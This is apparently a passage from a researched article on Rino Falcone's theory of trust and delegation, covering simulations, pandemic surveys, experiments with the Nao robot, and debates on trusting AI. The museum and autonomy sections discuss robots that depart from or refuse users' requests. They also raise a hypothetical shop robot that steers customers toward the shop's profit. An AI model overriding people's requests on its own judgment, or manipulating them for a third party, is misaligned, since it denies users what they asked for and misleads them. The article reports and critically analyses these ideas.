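An invented example shows why the environment matters. Two couriers are always willing to work. The first has an ability of 0.8 and has only driven on clear roads, so he has delivered 80% of his parcels. The second has an ability of 0.9 but has driven in bad weather, which cut his opportunity to 0.7, so he has delivered only 63%. Today the weather is equally bad for both. An agent that compares only their records would hire the first, even though his chance of success is now 56% (0.8 × 0.7) and the second's is 63%. An agent that assesses ability separately from opportunity would hire the second.

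Simulations can only partly test this reasoning, because the programmer decides what makes a delivery succeed. If success in the simulation depends on ability, willingness and opportunity, agents that reason about those three things have an obvious advantage, as long as their beliefs are accurate.

The group next studied how to trust a stranger with no track record. From 2008, Falcone and Castelfranchi worked on inferring trustworthiness from categories such as profession. *From Manifesta to Krypta* (2013), which they wrote with Piunti and Matteo Venanzi, describes inferring hidden qualities (*krypta*), such as skill or honesty, from visible signs (*manifesta*), such as a doctor's white coat.

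Categories are most useful in large societies, where agents rarely meet the same partner twice. Suppose an agent has hired 100 different partners out of 1,000. It has no direct experience of the other 900, but if the partners fall evenly into five professions, it has about twenty past results for each, enough for a rough estimate of any new partner. In 2020 Falcone, Sapienza and Pasquale De Meo argued that in large communities categories can be a better guide than direct experience.

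This works only if the category is relevant to the task and its members are fairly alike. If plumbers from one guild succeed 80% of the time and outsiders 60%, hiring from the guild is sensible on average, but the best plumber in town may still be an outsider, and an agent that always hires from the guild will never find out. Visible signs of membership can also mislead, since people who aren't doctors can wear white coats.

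In 2015 Falcone, Sapienza and Castelfranchi called this kind of inference "prejudice" and wrote of its "positive power". That is reasonable for software agents choosing among strangers. But among people, the same rule harms trustworthy individuals who are turned away because of their group's record. An evaluation based only on the trustor's successes would miss this harm.

Falcone and Sapienza also simulated populations at risk of flooding to study how the authorities, other sources of information and impulsiveness affect people's decisions. In a 2024 paper, they extended this work to the precautions people take before a flood.

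### Surveys during the pandemic

COVID-19 led the group to study trust among real people on a large scale. On 28 March 2020, early in Italy's epidemic, Falcone, Castelfranchi and Elisa Colì published an article on the trust the country would need. Later that year, with Sapienza, Felletti and Fabio Paglieri, they published a survey in *Frontiers in Psychology* on Italians' trust in their public institutions. They argued that the outbreak had "reconfigured" that trust.

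To establish such a change, researchers need to know how much people trusted the same institutions beforehand. A cross-sectional survey, which questions each person only once, can't measure that directly. Researchers can ask people whether their trust has changed, but feelings about the crisis may affect how people remember their earlier views. If respondents choose whether to take part, people who distrust public institutions may also be less willing to answer questions from a public research institute, which would make the country look more trusting than it is, even with a larger sample.

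Falcone and six colleagues then studied trust in vaccines. *Trusting COVID-19 vaccines as individual and social goal* (*Scientific Reports*, 2022) treats vaccination as something people may want both for themselves and for society. The distinction follows from the theory, in which trust always relates to a particular goal. Someone might trust a vaccine to keep her out of hospital but doubt that it will stop her infecting her parents, and her answer to a single question about whether she trusts vaccines would not show this difference.

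Here too, a single survey cannot show what causes what. People may accept a vaccine because they trust it, or they may decide to have it first, perhaps because their employer requires it, and come to trust it afterwards. Researchers would have to question the same people before and after vaccination to begin to separate the two. Sapienza and Falcone also published a systematic review of other studies on trust and vaccine acceptance. Such a review can show whether a link recurs in different countries, but it has the same difficulty identifying causes if the underlying studies are cross-sectional.

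## What is he working on now, and what does he say about trusting AI?

Falcone now spends much of his time building the theory of delegation into robots and testing how people react to them. His main partner is Filippo Cantucci, an electronics engineer who, according to ISTC-CNR's *Filippo Cantucci*, has ten years' experience in human–robot interaction. Falcone's newest robot paper, *Trustworthiness Assessment of an Adaptive and Explainable Robot in a Real Environment*, appeared in the *International Journal of Social Robotics* in October 2025, according to the bibliography page *Rino Falcone*. Earlier that year, he and his colleagues published an online experiment testing what makes people trust a robot.

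### A robot that complains

In *The Role of Robot Competence, Autonomy, and Personality on Trust Formation* (2025), Cantucci, Marini and Falcone asked 373 Italian speakers to build a tower of four coloured blocks on a web page with Nao, a small humanoid robot. Each time participants told Nao to move a block, they saw a video of the robot pressing a button, and the block moved on the screen.

Each participant worked with one of eight versions of the robot. Nao either completed the tower or failed. It either moved only the piece the participant had named (literal help) or also moved the next one (overhelp). It was also either agreeable or disagreeable. The agreeable Nao stood up, gestured, made eye contact and said how great it was to work together. The disagreeable one stayed seated, spoke slowly and quietly, and complained that moving the pieces was boring.

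Participants then rated their cognitive trust (a judgement of what the robot can do) and affective trust (a feeling towards it) from 1 to 6. Success raised average cognitive trust from 2.96 to 4.61 and affective trust from 3.10 to 3.86. An agreeable manner raised affective trust from 2.95 to 4.01 but had no significant effect on cognitive trust.

The researchers also asked how closely participants would guide Nao in building another tower. In the table, a higher score means participants would leave more to the robot.

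| Version of Nao | Literal help | Overhelp |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeable, succeeded | 3.27 | 4.15 |
| Agreeable, failed | 3.03 | 2.16 |
| Disagreeable, succeeded | 4.10 | 4.12 |
| Disagreeable, failed | 2.25 | 2.76 |

With the agreeable robot, initiative helped if Nao was competent and hurt if it was not, which makes sense because a robot that gets things wrong does more damage when it acts unasked. With the disagreeable robot, initiative made no significant difference. Cantucci and colleagues also wrote that competence made no difference to people who dealt with it, but their averages contradict this. Success raised the disagreeable robot's score by 1.85 points with literal help and by 1.36 with overhelp. Competence mattered least for the agreeable robot that did only what people asked, where the gap was 0.24.

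The figures have two other problems. On the questionnaire, 1 meant leaving Nao alone and 5 meant directing every move, so the researchers must have reversed the scores before reading high ones as delegation. If they did not, people wanted more control over the competent robot. They also wrote that overhelp made people warm to the disagreeable robot, but their printed averages show the opposite, with 3.13 for literal help and 2.77 for overhelp.

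The main finding is that people delegate to a robot because they think it is capable, whether or not they like it. In the researchers' statistical model, the robot's success raised the delegation score by about 1.29 points. Of this, 0.70 was a direct effect, and 0.59 came from success increasing cognitive trust (the belief that the robot is capable), which in turn increased delegation. Affective trust (liking the robot) had no significant effect. The researchers controlled what the robot did but not how much people trusted it, so the split between the direct effect and the effect through trust is less certain than the total.

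The link between success and cognitive trust also comes partly from how cognitive trust was measured. One of the four items in the cognitive score was the robot's competence, and people who have just watched a robot fail will naturally rate it as less competent. The researchers acknowledged the other limits. Participants watched videos instead of meeting a robot, and they answered questions about delegating instead of delegating.

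The experiment could have been a good test of the idea that trust depends on willingness as well as ability. A courier who grumbles that he hopes the job will be over soon seems less willing, so by Castelfranchi and Falcone's formula a client should trust him less. Yet the grumbling Nao did no worse on delegation overall. Perhaps participants took the complaints as a performance rather than a sign of what the robot would do. None of the eight trust items directly measured whether Nao seemed willing, so the study is inconclusive on this point.

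### How a robot decides to depart from a request

The experiments in museums came first. Earlier museum robots mainly found their way around and recited descriptions. One of them, Rhino, raised attendance by at least half, but it did not learn what visitors liked. In *Autonomous Critical Help by a Robotic Assistant* (2022), Cantucci and Falcone gave the robot Nao models of the visitor and the museum's curators, and had it choose a virtual tour that suited both. They tried it on 26 people and judged the results satisfactory but preliminary.

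*Effects of Robot's Adaptive Autonomy on Users Experience in a Museum Scenario* (Cantucci, Marini and Falcone, 2024) reports a later, larger experiment with 84 visitors recruited at the Palazzo delle Esposizioni, an exhibition centre in Rome. Nao could choose from 344 artworks, spread evenly over the periods of art history. It asked visitors which period they liked most, which periods didn't interest them, how much detail they wanted and how well they tolerated crowds.

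Suppose a visitor asks for Renaissance art, has no interest in contemporary art and dislikes crowds. For a literal tour, Nao picks the most important Renaissance works. For a tour based on critical help, it also considers how full each simulated room is and assumes, without being told, that she would like to see outstanding works in comfort. If the best Renaissance rooms are packed and a quiet room has a major Baroque painting, Nao may show her that painting instead. The program can also explain why it departed from her request.

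Every visitor took both kinds of tour, in varying order, and rated each from 1 to 5. Average satisfaction with the tour was 3.17 for literal help and 3.52 for critical help. Satisfaction with the robot's behaviour was higher for literal help, at 3.82, than for critical help, at 3.48. Cantucci and colleagues had expected critical help to score higher on both.

The wording of the question may explain some of the drop. Visitors were asked how satisfied they were with the robot's choice compared with the artistic habits they had described. A robot that deliberately looks beyond those habits will probably score lower, even if the visitor is glad of the result. The gain in satisfaction with the tour is also hard to interpret, because Nao simulated crowds by spoiling the pictures and adding background noise. Some visitors may have preferred the critical tour because they could see and hear it better.

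Even so, Falcone and Castelfranchi had described this clash in the 1990s, when they wrote about helpers who cause conflict by trying to help. People can like what they got and still object to how the helper decided. A robot that explains its choice might reduce the objection, and one that asks first would avoid most of it, but people would have to answer more questions.

A harder problem is whose interests the robot serves. Cantucci and Falcone assumed that the curators want to satisfy visitors, for example by leading them to an important collection they have never heard of. In a shop, the same program could lead customers to whatever earns the shop the most and describe it as something they had overlooked a need for. The shop would carefully write the model of its own goals in advance, while the robot would model the customer from a few quick answers.

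Falcone's idea of autonomy makes this more pressing because it includes the freedom to refuse. In *Human-robot interaction through adjustable social autonomy* (2022), Cantucci, Falcone and Castelfranchi argued that a trustworthy robot has to adapt to people's agency as well as being accurate, private and secure. They repeated Falcone and Castelfranchi's definition of autonomy as the possibility of departing from a request, including by refusing it.

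### Real and believed dependence

To help someone in this way, a machine needs to know what the person needs and what she thinks she needs. Falcone returned to this problem in 2022 with his oldest collaborator, Castelfranchi. *Grounding Human Machine Interdependence Through Dependence and Trust Networks* describes societies of people and machines as dependence networks, patterns of who needs whom and for what.

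They began with power, meaning an agent's ability and resources to carry out a task. Agent *i* objectively depends on agent *j* for a task τ if *i* lacks the power to do it and *j* has that power:

ObjDep(*i*, *j*, τ) = LoPow(*i*, τ) ∧ Pow(*j*, τ)

This holds whether or not either of them knows it. Subjective dependence is what *i* believes about the same two facts:

SubjDep(*i*, *j*, τ) = Bel*ᵢ*(LoPow(*i*, τ)) ∧ Bel*ᵢ*(Pow(*j*, τ))

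An agent has power if its chance of success is above a high threshold and lacks it if the chance is below a low one. Between the two thresholds, it is uncertain whether the agent has power.

Suppose the thresholds are 0.8 and 0.3, and Marta has to translate a letter from German. She has a 0.1 chance of getting it right and a translation program has a 0.9 chance, so she depends on the program. But if she thinks the program's chance is only 0.5, she will not rely on it, and may pay a translator she did not need. Now suppose the letter is in an old dialect and the program's real chance is 0.2. If she still believes it is 0.9, she will rely on the program and get a bad translation.

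Real dependence determines whether relying on someone works, while believed dependence determines whom people turn to and how hard they can bargain. A program has to represent both, because with information only about Marta's real needs it could not explain why she never asked it for help, and with information only about her beliefs it could not detect that she was about to rely on it for something it could not do. Falcone and Castelfranchi concluded that artificial agents need a theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe and want.

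They also concluded that being needed and trusted is a source of power, a kind of capital that rests on beliefs, so others can increase or destroy it by changing those beliefs. Standard studies of social networks tend to miss this. If a rumour spreads that a translator is careless, he will lose clients even though his translations are no worse.

Falcone and Castelfranchi also argued that an agent who does not know it can do something does not have the power to do it. Marta, for example, might have learned enough German at school to read a simple letter without realizing it, and would gain that power just by discovering that she can. As a first approximation, though, they assumed that agents are right about their own goals, actions and resources. This simplifies the model but seems to exclude people who rely on a machine for something they don't realize they could do themselves, which may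 be one of the most common mistakes people make with capable software.

The formula is also narrower than Falcone and Castelfranchi's explanation of it. In the explanation, they counted someone as dependent even if using another agent's resources is merely more convenient, but the formula covers only someone who lacks the power altogether. Someone who could translate a letter in an hour but uses a program to do it in a second depends on the program under the explanation but not under the formula.

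Falcone and Sapienza followed this up with a 2023 case study on trust in dependence networks and a 2024 paper on agents with partial knowledge of their network. CNR's publication list includes both.

### Smart devices and patient care

Since 2018 Falcone has also written about the Internet of Things, everyday objects that exchange data over a network. He asks how much autonomy users will grant their devices. A heating system might report the temperature, suggest a change, or make the change itself, and a user might allow one of these but not the next. In their 2023 papers, Sapienza and Falcone treated the relation between user and device as a collaboration in which trust and autonomy affect each other.

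The TrustPACTX project, which ran from 2023 to 2025, extended the research on trust to patient care, where mistakes matter more than in a virtual museum. A robot that departs from a request could protect a patient who has overlooked a danger, or override a choice that the patient had good reason to make.

### What he says about trusting AI

Falcone's public statements follow closely from the theory. One of his main positions is that machines also have to be able to trust, whereas most discussion of trust in AI concerns whether people should trust machines. The title of a 2023 paper he wrote with Sapienza, Cantucci and Castelfranchi, *To be trustworthy and to trust: The new frontier of intelligent systems*, summarizes this position.

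Anyone who delegates has to judge whom to rely on. A hospital robot that asks a nurse to finish moving a patient is trusting the nurse, so it needs to estimate whether the nurse is able, willing and free to do it. If it trusts too little, it will keep interrupting or try to do everything alone. But people can also exploit a machine's trust, for example by claiming to be a doctor to get a robot to unlock a medicine cabinet. Participants in the 1998 workshop made the same point about deception in general.

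In their 2022 paper *Computational cognitive modeling of trust. Theoretical results and practical applications*, Sapienza, Cantucci and Falcone argued that trust becomes more important as interactions with machines become more complex. More autonomous machines require richer models of trust, though simple models may be enough for simple machines.

Falcone discussed generative AI, which produces text and images, in an Italian essay whose title means "What it means to trust artificial intelligence today". The essay grew out of a seminar that a social policy journal with ties to the trade union confederation CGIL held on 14 June 2023. According to the contents pages of La Rivista delle Politiche Sociali's *Innovazione sociale, intelligenza artificiale, bisogni sociali insoddisfatti* (2024), he covered generative AI and theory of mind, then generative AI and trust, and ended with risks, opportunities,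 precautions and prospects. In the part on trust, he distinguished *affidabilità intrinseca*, how dependable a system is in itself, from *affidabilità di utilizzo*, how dependable it is in use.

Such a distinction is useful because a good system can still be a bad choice for a particular job. A program that writes fluent summaries may be dependable for a student who checks them against the original but dangerous for a lawyer who does not. In *Introduzione*, the journal's editors, Dettori and Pennacchi (2023), thought that public debate on AI had been superficial, and presented Falcone's essay as one of two that focus on the technology's risks and challenges. The other, by Beniamino Lapadula, focuses on jobs.

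In a broader statement, for which Falcone is the contact, the T3 group argues that protocols, system designs and clear rules are not enough to create trust in technology, because trust is a mental state and depends on the social context. On this view, patients might not trust a medical program even if a government certified it as safe, or might trust it for tasks the certificate does not cover. According to ISTC-CNR, the group also thinks people should take control of how artificial agents evolve, since these agents can change on their own.

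Rules still matter more to trust than the statement implies. By Castelfranchi and Falcone's own account of control, a patient who knows that inspectors test a program has a reason to believe it works.

### Can anyone trust a machine?

Some philosophers think the whole discussion rests on a mistake, because people can rely on machines but cannot trust them. In 1986 the moral philosopher Annette Baier distinguished the two by arguing that trust, unlike reliance, can be betrayed. Kant's neighbours could tell the time by his regular walks, and if he slept in one day they might be disappointed, but he would not have let them down. Similarly, a satnav that sends a driver into a river has malfunctioned but has not betrayed her, because it never owed her anything and bore her neither good nor ill will.

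This also reflects a practical worry that people who speak of trusting an AI system may blame it when it fails, and that the company that built it may escape responsibility.

Falcone's definition allows a direct reply, because it places trust in the trustor's mind and allows the trustee to be a tool. A driver who believes her satnav is accurate and decides to follow it therefore trusts it, even though it has no intentions. Trust between people also involves beliefs about promises, honesty and good will, so Baier described a richer kind of trust. The driver can also trust the manufacturer and hold it responsible.

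This answers the objection partly by choosing a wider meaning of "trust", and a philosopher who prefers the narrower one need not accept it. A better argument comes from Falcone's robots. A visitor who relies on a clock only has to judge whether it works. With a robot that may reinterpret her request, she also has to judge which of her interests it will put first and whether it will do what she asked at all. These judgments are much closer to the ones people make about a human helper's willingness, even if the robot feels nothing and cannot betray anyone.

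The T3 statement partly supports the other side, because the group allows trust only where people see a risk of being cheated. Since a tool cannot cheat, this condition, taken literally, would rule out trust in most machines, including the satnav, and bring the group close to Baier's view. Falcone's wider definition fits his research better, because his robots can fail or misjudge people but have no motive to cheat them.

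### Peace research

Falcone has also turned to questions of war and peace. In 2018 he took part in a round table on cyber and autonomous weapons. CNR lists his name on two volumes from 2026, both with Salvatore Capasso, Claudia Pennacchiotti and Adriana Valente. One is *La ricerca come avanguardia della pace* ("Research as the vanguard of peace"). The other, also with Luca Simione, is *Dinamiche di pace positiva* ("Dynamics of positive peace"). Peace researchers use "positive peace" to mean the social conditions that sustain peace, such as justice and cooperation, rather than the mere absence of fighting.
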